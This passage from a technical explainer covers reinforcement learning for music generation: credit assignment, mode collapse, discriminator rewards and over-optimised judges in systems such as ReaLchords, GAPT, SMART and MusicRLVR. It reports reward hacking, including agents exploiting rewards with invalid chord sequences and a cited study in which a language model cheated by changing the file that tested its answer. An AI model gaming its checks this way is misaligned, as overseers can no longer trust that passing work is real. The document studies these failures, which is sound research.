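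ORGAN also divides the reward for a duplicate sequence by the number of copies. If the generator writes a melody worth 0.9 five times, each copy earns 0.18, less than a unique melody worth 0.3. This discourages exact copies, but changing one note avoids the penalty. Guimaraes and colleagues suggest penalizing similar sequences instead.

### RL-Musician's counterpoint task

Counterpoint is the art of combining melodies. RL-Musician composes fifth species counterpoint, a traditional exercise in which a student receives a slow melody of whole notes, called the *cantus firmus*, and writes a second melody to go with it. The second melody can mix long and short notes.

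The user supplies the cantus firmus and the first and last notes of the new line, and the program fills in the rest from left to right. Each action adds a note with one of four lengths, at the same pitch as the previous note or up to seven scale steps above or below it. That makes 60 possible actions, but fifteen rules of rhythm, melody and harmony exclude many of them. For instance, the same pitch can't sound three times in a row. After a leap larger than a third, the melody must move by step in the opposite direction, so the toy agent's C G C G would be illegal from the third note.

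According to Lysenko's project documentation, the episode ends when the new line is as long as the cantus firmus. The agent can't postpone the ending, although it can fit in more notes by making them shorter. Lysenko's code gives a reward of 0 after each note before the last, unless no legal note remains, in which case the episode ends with a penalty. An early version from 2019 also gave its reward only at the end. In that version, according to the documentation, the episode ended when the agent submitted its piano roll, a grid of pitches and times.

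The finished piece receives five scores, which have equal weight in the reported experiment:

- a penalty for fragments that repeat immediately
- up to 1 point for using the available pitches evenly
- up to 1 point for a single, sufficiently high climax
- a penalty for nine or more consecutive notes within a narrow range
- up to 1 point for the number of leaps, with the maximum at three and nothing for none or for seven or more

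Lysenko includes the first two to avoid trivial results, so the program does guard against loops, but through its rules and what it measures. The paper notes that systems such as RL Tuner give rewards immediately and doesn't argue against doing so. It explains the wait by comparing composing to exploring a tree in which each legal note is a branch, each finished piece is a leaf, and only the leaves have rewards.

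Some of the scores also depend on later notes, since a high note is the climax only until a higher one follows.

RL-Musician completes the piece at random many times, keeps the beginnings of the best completions, adds a note and repeats. It doesn't train a policy. In the reported experiment, it tried 30,000 completions before choosing the second note and 5,000 before choosing the eighth. It kept five beginnings at a time to avoid committing to one too early.

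These random completions resemble SeqGAN's rollouts, but RL-Musician looks for the best one rather than the average. In the "Frère Jacques" example it would choose C, because one of its completions scored 0.9, while SeqGAN would favour G. A search can keep the exact melody it found, so the bad completions don't matter, whereas SeqGAN's generator has to write the rest again each time and may do it badly.

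For a 12-bar cantus firmus attributed to the composer Johann Joseph Fux, the program found a piece that scored 2.868 out of 3, with no penalties for loops or narrow ranges. Almost all other runs reached similar scores. This shows that the search works well with terminal rewards on short pieces. Lysenko measured the music only with the rules the program was optimizing, so we can't tell from the scores whether it is good.

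### Other ways to spread the final score over the notes

Rollouts from the current policy preserve the terminal objective. Each one ends in a real final score, so even a few give an unbiased estimate of the score that policy would get on average. Yu and colleagues suggest using a simpler generator for the rollouts to save time, but the average then estimates how well that generator would finish the melody.

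The averages are estimates for individual choices, not extra rewards for the agent to add up. Suppose one melody has estimates of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 and a final score of 0.4, while another has estimates of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 and a final score of 0.9. Adding everything up would favour the first melody, 2.8 to 2.4, although the second has the higher final score.

The rollouts can be replaced by a learned *critic*, a second network that estimates the final score to expect after each possible next token. In *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction* (2016), Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues trained one for machine translation and spelling correction. A critic's estimates are less noisy than individual sampled scores, but its errors can push the policy in the wrong direction, so using one preserves the terminal objective only if the estimates are exact. Early critics sometimes gave very high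 values to words the translator almost never chose, and the researchers had to add a penalty to keep those values down.

The translation critic also received the correct translation during training, which made its task easier. A composer has no correct melody to give the critic, so the same method would probably work less well for music.

It is safer to use the critic as a *baseline*, a number subtracted from the actual score. If the critic predicted 0.55 before a note was chosen and the melody scores 0.6, that note gets credit for 0.05. As long as the baseline doesn't depend on which note the agent chooses, subtracting it makes the updates less noisy without changing their average. In one German–English test, this method scored 22.24 BLEU, ahead of training directly on the critic's estimates (21.66) and next-word prediction (19.33). On a larger English–French dataset, with next-word prediction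 added to both methods, training on the critic's estimates scored higher (30.85 to 29.83), which suggests that accepting some bias to reduce noise can be worthwhile.

Bahdanau and colleagues also rewarded each token for the change it made to the score of the unfinished translation:

r_t = R(y₁ … y_t) − R(y₁ … y_t₋₁)

With γ = 1, these rewards sum to the final score plus a constant, so this form of potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy.

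RL-Musician's score for leaps shows how this would work. By default, a line with one to seven leaps scores 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 0.9, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 points, respectively. If each leap were rewarded by the change in score, the first would earn 0.8, the second and third 0.1 each, the fourth −0.1 and the fifth −0.4. The rewards for a line with five leaps would total 0.5, the same as its final score.

This method needs a meaningful score for fragments, which SeqGAN's discriminator can't provide. It also helped Bahdanau and colleagues only moderately, whereas their training failed completely without the slowly updated copy of the critic that they used to calculate the critic's targets.

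| Method | Credit for a note | Preserves the terminal objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | Average score of sampled completions | Yes, on average, if they use the current policy |
| Learned critic | Estimated final score | Only if the estimates are exact |
| Critic as baseline | Actual score minus the estimate | Yes, on average |
| Score differences | Change in the score so far | Yes, with γ = 1 |

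### Sampling in proportion to the reward

All these methods look for the policy with the highest expected reward, which can be one that writes the same melody every time. *Generative flow networks*, or GFlowNets, instead aim to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to its terminal reward, so a melody worth 6 points should appear twice as often as one worth 3.

We can define the flow through an unfinished melody as the total reward of all its completions. If the completions of C D E C have a total reward of 60 and those of C D E G have 20, and no other fourth note is possible, the agent should choose C three-quarters of the time after C D E. When we multiply these probabilities along a whole melody, the intermediate flows cancel, leaving the melody's reward divided by the total reward of all melodies. There are usually too many completions to add up, so a network learns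 to estimate the flows.

A GFlowNet trained perfectly on the toy agent's original score would write one of the two fully alternating melodies only about once in ten million attempts, because there are 43 million melodies and every one earns some reward. But its average score would be 22.3, barely better than the 21.7 from choosing notes at random. Raising the rewards to a power before training would favour the best melodies more strongly, but with a high enough power, nearly all the output would again be C G C G.

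## Live chord accompaniment that repeats safe chords

A program that accompanies a live player has to choose each note or chord before hearing the melody note that will sound with it. RL-Duet rewards its agent for every note. The later ReaLchords and its successor, Generative Adversarial Post-Training (GAPT), give a single reward for the whole piece at the end, but their agents still tended to repeat a few chords that fit almost any melody. GAPT's agent chose more varied chords when its reward also measured whether they resembled ones a person would write.

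### RL-Duet's six reward networks

RL-Duet generates one line of a Bach-style duet to accompany a line that a person plays. *RL-Duet* argues against hand-written rules partly because they conflict, since some reward repetition and others penalize it. The reward for each note is mainly the probability that neural networks trained on Bach's chorales assign to it in context.

A single network can give high scores to some dull or unpleasant passages, which the paper calls "fooling instances", and an agent in training may find them. To guard against this, RL-Duet averages the scores of six networks that see different parts of the music:

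| Number of networks | What each one sees |
|---|---|
| 3 | Both lines, up to the note it scores |
| 1 | Both lines, before and after |
| 1 | Only the agent's line, before and after |
| 1 | Only the human's line, before and after |

If one network wrongly gives a dull note a probability of 0.9 and the other five give it 0.1, the average is only 0.23. But averaging helps only when the networks make different mistakes. Networks trained to predict notes often overrate repeated ones, as the Note RNN did, so all six may make that mistake. RL-Duet also deducts 1 point when a note repeats too many times. The average probability can't exceed 1, so the deduction cancels even the highest possible reward for that note.

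Bach's lines in the test set average 3.25 different pitches per bar. RL-Duet's lines average 0.12 more, and lines from a network trained only to predict the next note average 0.90 fewer. In a listening test with 125 people and 2,000 votes, RL-Duet won 58% of its comparisons with that network. The paper doesn't test a version with a single reward network, so it's unclear how much the other five contributed.

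### What ReaLchords rewards

ReaLchords plays chords under a melody. At each sixteenth note, for up to 256 steps (64 beats), it can start a chord, hold the current one or stay silent. Its designers first tried a method similar to RL-Duet's, using models of existing music to score the chords. *Adaptive Accompaniment with ReaLchords* reports that every agent trained this way just repeated the same chord, despite a penalty for repetition.

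They then trained two kinds of network to score how well the chords fit the melody. The *contrastive* network turns the melody into one list of numbers and the chords into another. Training makes the lists similar when both come from the same song and dissimilar when they come from different songs, and the reward is their similarity. The *discriminative* network reads the melody and chords together and estimates the probability that they are a real pair. The contrastive network mainly improved harmony, while the discriminative network mainly improved timing.

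A network that reads the whole piece can give it a low score because of one short mistake. A version called ReaLchords-M adds networks that score fragments, from half the full length down to a sixteenth, with neighbouring fragments overlapping by half. A full-length piece has 31 of the shortest fragments, each four beats long. With these added networks, the melody note belonged to the chord 54.3% of the time, compared with 48.2% without them and 70.9% in human-written songs.

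The designers say the fragment scores improve credit assignment. But the training procedure adds up all the rewards and penalties and gives the agent the total with its last token, so the agent doesn't receive the reward for a good bar any sooner. The fragment scores change what the reward measures, because a piece with one bad bar can still score well on its other fragments.

ReaLchords also has three penalties, each of which deducts points for every step at fault. One applies to chords held for more than eight beats and another to silence, if the agent is silent for more than 4% of the time while the melody is playing. The third applies when the agent stops before the melody does. The designers removed these penalties in turn:

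| Version | Overlong chords | Silence | Pieces that stop early |
|---|---|---|---|
| All penalties | 0.02% | 4.90% | 0% |
| No repetition penalty | 0.78% | 4.81% | 0% |
| No repetition or silence penalty | 0.32% | 26.50% | 0% |
| No penalties | 0.29% | 27.85% | 0% |
| Human-written songs | 0.71% | 2.83% | 0% |

The silence penalty made the biggest difference. An agent that stays silent can't play a wrong chord, and even the finished system often waited a few beats before joining in. Overlong chords weren't much of a problem even without the repetition penalty, since they were about as common as in human-written songs. As described, that penalty covers only a chord that the agent holds, so it wouldn't stop an agent from alternating between two chords or striking the same one again every few beats.

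The paper says that many pieces stop early without the third penalty, but its figures don't support this. None of the ReaLchords pieces stopped early, and only 0.38% of the pieces from a version trained without the reward networks did.

Even with all three penalties, the agent's chord lengths varied less than those in human-written songs (an entropy of 1.35, compared with 2.19). The designers thought the agent was choosing "safer" progressions.

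### Why a score for the whole piece favours safe chords

Wu, Brade and colleagues developed GAPT after seeing the same problem (*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, 2025). They dropped the fragment scores and gave each piece a single coherence score, calculated with contrastive and discriminative networks that take the whole piece as input. An agent trained on this score and a set of rule penalties played chords that fit the melody but kept repeating a few simple ones.

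An agent can match most of the opening of "Frère Jacques" with a single chord. The first four bars are C D E C twice, then E F G twice, with each G lasting two beats. A C major chord contains C, E and G, so an agent that plays it throughout matches the melody on 12 of the 16 beats, or 75%. In Wu and colleagues' test songs, the human-written chords contain the melody note 72.7% of the time.

Repeating a safe chord has an even greater advantage when the agent has no access to the upcoming notes. Suppose half the bars of a song suit C major, a quarter suit F major and a quarter suit G major, and the agent can't predict which comes next. The right chord fits 75% of the notes in a bar, and a wrong one fits 40%. An agent that always plays C major fits 57.5% of the notes on average. One that varies its chords in the same proportions as the song picks the right chord in 37.5% of bars and fits 53.1%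 of the notes. Always playing C major still earns more if the reward is the average for the whole piece, given at the end.

GAPT's coherence score comes from neural networks and is more complicated than this percentage, but those networks were trained only to distinguish matching melodies and chords from mismatched ones. The mismatched chords also came from real songs, so nothing in the training marked a progression as bad for being dull. Even when several progressions score about equally well, an agent often settles on a few of them, as *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

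Wu and colleagues gave the reward at the end of the piece in all their experiments. Their results show that an agent can become repetitive under a terminal reward, but not whether giving the same reward chord by chord would have made it more or less repetitive. Comparing their system with RL-Duet can't answer this question either, because the two differ in their music, reward networks and training methods.

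### Rewarding chords that look human

To make the agent more varied, Wu and colleagues trained a discriminator alongside it, as in SeqGAN. If D(y) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a finished chord sequence y came from human-written songs, the agent's reward for the piece is

R = R_coherence + R_rules + R_adv, where R_adv = −log(1 − D(y))

The last term, the adversarial reward, is 0 at D = 0, when the discriminator rates the chords as certain to be the agent's. It rises to 0.69 at D = 0.5 and 2.30 at D = 0.9.

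The discriminator reads one sequence at a time, but it can still penalize a lack of variety. If it sees equal numbers of human and generated sequences, the ideal discriminator gives

D(y) = p_human(y) / (p_human(y) + p_agent(y))

where p_human and p_agent are how often each source produces y. Some invented frequencies show the effect:

| Chord progression | Share of human pieces | Share of agent's pieces | D | Adversarial reward |
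|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safe chord throughout | 1% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A progression equally common in both | 1% | 1% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| A progression the agent neglects | 10% | 1% | 0.91 | 2.40 |

The more the agent overuses a progression, the less reward it gets for playing it once the discriminator has learned to detect the overuse. A fixed rule against repetition can't adapt to the agent's behavior.

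The discriminator receives only the chords, so the coherence score measures whether they fit the melody. Wu and colleagues also tried giving the discriminator the melody, but the agent's chords then fit the melody less well and were less varied. They suspect that the discriminator had memorized particular pairs of melodies and chords.

Giving the adversarial reward only once also avoids a loop that *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes in agents that receive it at every step. Since −log(1 − D) is never negative, an agent can gain by taking extra steps. In the paper's example, an expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while another agent goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before continuing to the goal. An ideal discriminator gives D = 1/2 for moving from 1 to 2, 2/3 for moving to the goal and 0 for moving back, so the rewards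 are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With γ = 0.99, the total is 1.78 for the expert's route and 2.44 for the detour.

### When the discriminator learns

If the discriminator improves too quickly, every sequence earns close to 0, which is the problem SeqGAN had with too little pretraining. Wu and colleagues therefore limited when the discriminator could learn:

1. During the first 200 updates to the agent, they updated the discriminator once for every five updates to the agent.
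2. After that, they updated it only when the adversarial reward, averaged over the agent's last three updates, was above 1.

For a single sequence, a reward of 1 corresponds to a D of about 0.63. In the second phase, the discriminator therefore learns only when it misclassifies many of the agent's chords as human. Over a run of 1,000 agent updates, the discriminator had 40 updates in the first phase and 27 in the second. Wu and colleagues don't compare this schedule with a simpler one, so we don't know how much it helped.

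### Harmony and diversity

Wu and colleagues measured harmony as the proportion of time that the chord contained the melody note. They measured diversity with the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of distinct kinds of chord sequence in a set. They tested the agents on songs from the three collections used in training and from a fourth, Wikifonia, which was not used in training. "Prediction only" is the network before reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues reproduced the ReaLchords agent themselves.

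| System | Harmony, test songs | Diversity, test songs | Harmony, Wikifonia | Diversity, Wikifonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| ReaLchords | 0.484 | 21.0 | 0.475 | 8.4 |
| GAPT without discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| GAPT | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Human-written chords | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The prediction-only network produces the most varied chords, but they often don't fit the melody. Reinforcement learning without the discriminator improves the fit but reduces variety. Adding the discriminator brings variety back almost to the human level on the test songs and slightly above it on Wikifonia.

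Wu and colleagues trained each reinforcement learning system three times. On the test songs, the discriminator raised average diversity from 20.9 to 25.5, with standard deviations of 1.1 and 1.5, so the gain is fairly clear. The gain in harmony, from 0.477 to 0.497, is less certain because it is close to GAPT's standard deviation of 0.017. The Vendi score isn't fully independent of the training, since it uses part of one of the contrastive reward networks to measure similarity.

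They repeated the comparison with GRPO, a training method that compares several accompaniments to the same melody. Diversity fell to 16.9 without the discriminator and was 26.6 with it. The collapse therefore wasn't specific to PPO, the method from their main experiments.

They also let the agents play with partners that could respond to them. One was another trained agent, which improvised a melody, and the others were human musicians.

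| System | Harmony, melody agent | Diversity, melody agent | Harmony, musicians | Diversity, musicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.650 | 18.1 | 0.448 | 12.5 |
| ReaLchords | 0.626 | 7.5 | 0.462 | 9.8 |
| GAPT without discriminator | 0.540 | 5.7 | – | – |
| GAPT | 0.648 | 12.9 | 0.467 | 11.8 |

The prediction-only network did best with the melody agent. That agent had learned to fit its melody to the chords it heard, so the network's mistakes mattered less. The network's harmony with the musicians was the lowest of the three.

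### Twelve musicians

The 12 musicians were experienced, most with more than ten years of practice. Each tried the prediction-only network, ReaLchords and GAPT in a test that Wu and colleagues describe as blind. With each system they played a set melody, improvised with a change of key halfway through, and improvised while watching the upcoming chords. They then rated how well the harmony matched, how quickly the system adapted and how much control they felt they had.

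GAPT had the highest average on all three questions. Its advantage over ReaLchords was statistically significant for speed and control but not for how well the harmony matched. One musician complained that ReaLchords "just keeps giving me the same two chords". The toy agent did the same with C and G.

The study doesn't show that the discriminator alone caused the improvement. The musicians didn't try GAPT without the discriminator, and the ReaLchords agent differed from GAPT in other ways. Wu and colleagues had trained that agent on one collection of songs instead of three, and without an entropy bonus.

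### The rules still mattered

GAPT has four rule penalties, for silence, stopping early, playing the same chord more than four times in a row, and breaking the format of the chord sequence. When Wu and colleagues removed all four penalties, the agent exploited its reward in a new way, by writing invalid sequences that held chords without first starting them properly. This made the harmony and diversity measures meaningless.

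This is surprising, because a discriminator should easily recognize a kind of sequence that never occurs in the data. One possible explanation is that the adversarial reward can't fall below 0. An agent that the discriminator always recognizes gets no adversarial reward but keeps its coherence reward, and the coherence networks were never trained on invalid sequences.

When Wu and colleagues restored only the penalty for invalid sequences, the agent worked again, with a harmony of 0.488 and a diversity of 25.1 on the test songs. The other three penalties therefore added little. Doubling the weight of all four penalties lowered harmony to 0.475 and diversity to 25.7, perhaps because it discouraged good chords that slightly broke a rule. Doubling the weight of the adversarial reward lowered harmony further, to 0.456, without making the chords more varied.

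### Would a stronger KL penalty have worked?

Wu and colleagues also used a KL penalty, which RL Tuner had used to keep its agent close to a model trained on data. They report that the penalty wasn't enough to prevent reward hacking, and their agent without the discriminator collapsed even with the penalty.

However, the only weight they report, β = 0.001, is very low. In RL Tuner's formula, a reward of r multiplies the odds of a choice by e^(r/β). At β = 0.001, a progression that scores 0.01 more than another has its odds multiplied by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The entropy bonus reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

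GAPT's agent wrote invalid sequences even with the KL penalty in place, which also suggests that the penalty was weak. ReaLchords produced them only without the penalty. The two systems differ in other ways, so this isn't conclusive.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that no fixed KL penalty can prevent collapse in every case. If the gap in reward between the best and second-best strategies is large enough relative to the penalty's weight, β, the optimal policy chooses the best strategy almost every time. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* finds that with a weak penalty the optimal policy itself tends to concentrate on few outputs. Neither result rules out that a heavier penalty could help GAPT, since the gap needed for collapse grows with β.

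*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.3 on a small language model. On the PantryPlan task, the heaviest penalty preserved much more diversity than a rival method that replays earlier solutions, and the model solved slightly more problems within eight attempts. On the MathIR task, the same penalty also preserved more diversity, but the model solved only 21% of problems, compared with 82% for the rival method. A heavier penalty might therefore have kept GAPT's chords varied, but perhaps with worse harmony.

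*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) compared both remedies. A language model had to reach a target number by combining three or four others, and it could cheat by changing the file that tested its answer. With KL weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01, it cheated more than 96% of the time. With a discriminator, it cheated 1% of the time, even though a tenth of the example answers that the discriminator learned to accept also contained cheats.

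They explain that a KL penalty compares the models token by token, so an answer that exploits the reward can avoid the penalty by reusing common tokens and patterns. A discriminator evaluates the whole answer. Chords may have the same problem, since each repeat of a common chord can be likely on its own even when the whole sequence is dull.

Unlike Wu and colleagues, they multiplied the discriminator's score by the task reward. An answer that the discriminator classifies as the model's own then earns almost nothing, even if it does well on the task. When they added the two rewards, the model could still earn something by cheating. Multiplying might also have helped against GAPT's invalid sequences, but nobody has reported trying it there.

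A discriminator can also rely on the wrong feature. When Damani and colleagues trained a model to write stories, a discriminator given the full text relied heavily on its length, and the length of the model's stories swung widely during training. Training became more stable when the discriminator instead received short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone.

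## Music models tuned on ratings and checks of whole pieces

The live accompaniment agent that Wu and colleagues trained without a discriminator kept repeating safe chords, even though it received its reward only at the end. Two other recent projects also give one reward per finished piece. Jonason, Casini and Sturm (2025), in *SMART*, tuned a piano model with a neural network that predicts how people would rate a recording. Liu and Tang (2026), in *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?*, trained language models to write melodies that pass a set of programmed checks. The models can't accumulate reward note by note, but both the rating predictor and the checks can still give a high score to poor music.

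### MusicRL and 300,000 preferences

*MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024) was the first work to tune a music generator on human preferences at scale. The researchers started from MusicLM, a model that turns text descriptions into audio. Users of a web version heard two clips for each description and could give a trophy to the one they preferred. The researchers trained a reward model on 300,000 of these choices and used its score for the whole clip as the reward.

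On new pairs, the judge's choice matched the user's 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers' own choices on 156 pairs also matched the users' only 60% of the time, so much of the error probably reflects differences in taste. Raters still preferred the model tuned with this judge to MusicLM in 74% of comparisons, excluding ties.

But the benefit didn't last. Training over-optimised for this judge in under 2,000 steps, while rewards for sound quality and for matching the text took about 10,000 steps to optimise. Cideron and colleagues therefore chose which version of each model to keep partly by listening to the music.

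### How SMART works

SMART's piano model writes MIDI, a format that lists which notes to play, when, and how hard. Jonason and colleagues first trained it on about 200,000 MIDI files and then repeated these steps 200 times:

1. A program makes up eight prompts, each with a random tempo and time signature, and the model writes eight pieces for each prompt.
2. A software piano turns the pieces into audio, which the program cuts to ten seconds.
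3. Meta Audiobox Aesthetics, a network trained on human ratings of short clips, predicts how enjoyable each piece is on a ten-point scale.
4. Training makes the pieces that scored above average for their prompt more likely and the others less likely.

The last step uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). If a piece earns reward r, its *advantage* is

(r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

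Suppose the eight pieces for one prompt have a mean score of 6.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A piece that scores 7.0 then has an advantage of 2, and every token in it gets that same advantage. SMART also uses a KL penalty with a weight of 0.04.

Other papers use similar rewards for larger works. *SymphonyGen* (2026) scores orchestral pieces by their similarity to a few reference recordings, and *MuseCritic* (2026) scores songs by the average of five predicted ratings.

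### What changed in the piano music

The tuned model wrote more notes, usually about 70 per piece, and more often played several at once. Beats without a note almost disappeared. The pieces covered a wider range of pitches, with more low notes, and a wider range of loudness, although they were softer overall. They also seemed to use more notes from outside the scale.

The judge's ratings help explain the missing pauses. The judge rates silence 3.24 for enjoyment, compared with 5.96 to 7.60 for eleven recordings of piano music, so filling empty beats is an easy way to raise the score. The added notes were often an improvement, because the original model sometimes wrote very few notes or none.

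Fourteen people from a university computer science department rated 30 clips each, half of them from the tuned model, without knowing which were which. On a scale from 1 to 10, the original model's clips averaged about 4.1, and the tuned model's averaged 1.22 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 1.83. This is fairly good evidence that the tuning made short clips more enjoyable, at least for this group. Both these clips and the ones the judge scored were only about ten seconds long, so neither the study nor the reward covers how a piece develops after that.

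The tuned pieces often received higher predicted ratings than the eleven recordings, which include performances by Oscar Peterson and Keith Jarrett. Jonason and colleagues take this as a sign of the judge's limitations. Listeners in their study gave the tuned pieces only about 5.3 out of 10.

### Over-optimisation

*Over-optimisation* is training on a judge's score past the point where true quality starts to fall, even though the score continues to rise. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports this pattern with many kinds of task and reward.

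It can happen even when the judge is nearly always right. Suppose the true quality of ordinary pieces is spread evenly from 1 to 8, and the judge scores all of them correctly. One piece in a thousand is a dull one worth 2 that the judge scores at 9. If we generate a number of pieces and keep the one with the highest score, the averages are:

| Pieces generated | Judge's score for the winner | True quality of the winner |
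|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 7.4 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| 1,000 | 8.6 | 4.2 |

The chance of finding an overrated piece is only 1% among ten pieces but 63% among a thousand, and when there is one, an overrated piece always scores highest. Reinforcement learning also moves a model towards whatever scores highest, so training for longer has much the same effect as choosing from more pieces.

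A judge trained on more ratings should make fewer such mistakes, but the benefit grows slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained judges on between 600 and 300,000 preferences and used a separate "gold" score as a proxy for true quality. The highest gold score that selection could reach rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of preferences. That square root grows by only about 40% over this range, while the number of preferences grows 500-fold.

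Jonason and colleagues tried to over-optimise SMART by training for 1,000 rounds instead of 200, both with and without the KL penalty. The predicted ratings rose further, but the pieces became much more alike. The researchers averaged 1,000 pieces into one chart of which notes sound when. The chart had distinct patterns instead of the blur that varied pieces would produce, so many pieces must have used the same notes at the same times. Nobody rated these pieces, so the experiment doesn't show whether individual pieces became less enjoyable.

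Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation*, report a clearer disagreement between a judge's scores and outside measures. Their judges were language models that accept audio, and they scored each clip on seven qualities, such as melody, rhythm and structure. After training with one of these judges, all seven scores rose, but three other automatic measures fell, one of them by about 15%. When asked for all seven scores at once, this judge gave seven identical scores for more than 98% of clips.

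Asking for each score separately improved all three outside measures at first. In a longer run, those measures got worse again while the judge's own score kept rising. Because the outside measures are also learned models, this shows only that their scores and the judge's diverged, and human listeners would be needed to determine which were right.

In SMART, Jonason and colleagues rewarded only predicted enjoyment. The three other Audiobox ratings rose too, but the same network predicts all four. Wang and colleagues tuned a small generator on the average of those four ratings. The average rose, but the music matched its description less well and scored lower on a separate predictor of musicians' ratings.

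### A reward made of checks

In Liu and Tang's system, MusicRLVR, each prompt asks for a melody that meets certain constraints, such as being in D minor, lasting sixteen bars and ending on A. There are eight kinds of constraint: key, metre, length, pitch range, last note, note durations, largest leap and form. The model writes the melody as text, and a program rather than a learned judge checks each constraint, much as programs check answers in mathematics and code.

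If the melody fails a validity gate, its reward is 0. Otherwise, with k constraints, the reward is

R = 0.7 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_k) / k + 0.3 × A

Each s is the score for one constraint and is 0 or 1, except for form. A is 1 if the melody meets every constraint and 0 otherwise.

The gate rejects any output that the program can't read as music, that contains repeat signs or chords, or that has fewer than eight notes or fewer than four bars. Without the gate, a two-note melody in the right key and range would score 0.35 on a prompt with four constraints.

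Partial credit matters because GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group. Suppose all eight melodies for a prompt meet two or three of its four constraints. An all-or-nothing reward gives each of them 0, so the model learns nothing from them. With partial credit they get 0.35 or 0.525, and training favours the better ones. Over the first 50 updates, 55% of groups had no differences in reward under the all-or-nothing version, compared with 31% under partial credit.

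### Credit for the form

A prompt about form asks for sixteen bars in four units of four bars, arranged as AABA, AABB or ABAB. Units with the same letter must be identical, and units with different letters must differ. The score is

s_form = 0.7e + 0.3c

where e is the proportion of bars that match where they should, and c is 1 if the units that should differ do differ. For a prompt that asks only for AABA, this gives:

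| Melody | e | c | Form score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four units with no matching bars | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Half the required bars match | 0.5 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Four identical units | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Seven of the eight required bars match | 0.875 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Correct AABA | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Writing the same unit four times therefore earns slightly more than getting half the form right, so a model might learn to do this early in training. It isn't a positive loop, because further copies earn nothing and a melody that isn't sixteen bars long gets no form credit. A correct melody also earns about twice as much as one that repeats the same unit four times.

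Liu and Tang tested an alternative they call symmetric credit. It gives four identical units a form score of 0 and gives partial credit for each bar that differs where it should.

### What the checks taught the model

Liu and Tang trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, for 300 updates and tested it on 2,180 prompts. The table shows how often the melody met every constraint. Each row below the standard reward shows the result of changing one part of that reward.

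| Reward | One to four constraints | Four constraints | Form prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 16.0% | 3.7% | 10.0% | 6.8% |
| Standard reward | 80.7% | 57.5% | 96.7% | 58.0% |
| All-or-nothing | 79.7% | 46.9% | 90.8% | 54.5% |
| Half partial credit, half bonus | 70.3% | 40.6% | 88.3% | 50.2% |
| No bonus for meeting every constraint | 75.3% | 49.4% | 90.8% | 55.3% |
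| Partial credit even if the gate rejects | 76.3% | 46.9% | 86.7% | 53.4% |
| Form score of 0 or 1 only | 77.7% | 48.1% | 90.0% | 54.6% |
| Symmetric form credit | 75.7% | 39.4% | 94.2% | 51.5% |

Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model from 2024, scored 38.0% on the first set without this training. Most of the improvement came from training on the checks rather than from partial credit, since the all-or-nothing reward alone raised the overall figure from 6.8% to 54.5%. Partial credit helped most on prompts with four constraints, which were harder than any in training.

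Weakening the gate lowered the results, but the model didn't learn to write fragments. All but one of its 2,180 melodies still passed the full gate. The untrained model fails the gate about half the time, so partial credit for rejected melodies may have made it slower to learn what a valid one looks like.

Without the bonus, 25 outputs failed the gate, compared with four under the standard reward. In 19 of the 25, the model repeated notes without bar lines until it reached the length limit. These outputs earned 0, so the reward can't have sustained the repetition, although it looks like the toy agent's loop. Liu and Tang don't explain why the model wrote them.

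The overall success rate doesn't rise or fall steadily with the mixture weight. It is 54.5% when the share of partial credit is 0, 50.2% at 0.5, 58.0% at 0.7 and 55.3% at 1. Each figure comes from one training run. Liu and Tang's significance tests compare the models prompt by prompt, so they don't show how much results would vary if training were repeated.

An earlier set of experiments suggests that results could vary a lot. The experiments started with a version of the model already trained on Irish folk tunes, which often wrote four identical units when asked for ABAB. After training with the standard reward, 12.5% of its melodies for form prompts had four identical units. That share was 54% when partial credit and the bonus had equal weight, 62% without the bonus, and 76% with symmetric credit, the only reward version that gives such melodies no form credit.

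When Liu and Tang repeated the standard training from the same starting model with a different random seed, success on form prompts was 38.3% instead of 80.8%. That gap is about as large as the ones between the different weights, so these results don't establish that the standard weights prevent copying. The result for symmetric credit is more solid because two runs agreed. It shows that removing the reward for an unwanted behavior doesn't always stop it.

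### What each kind of judge misses

Programmed checks cover only the properties on their list. If the toy agent's C G C G continued in quarter notes for eight bars of 4/4, it would pass the gate and could satisfy constraints on metre, length, range, durations and leaps. A repetitive melody can also pass the form check, which counts units as different if they differ in a single note. Fifteen identical bars and one altered note can pass as AABA.

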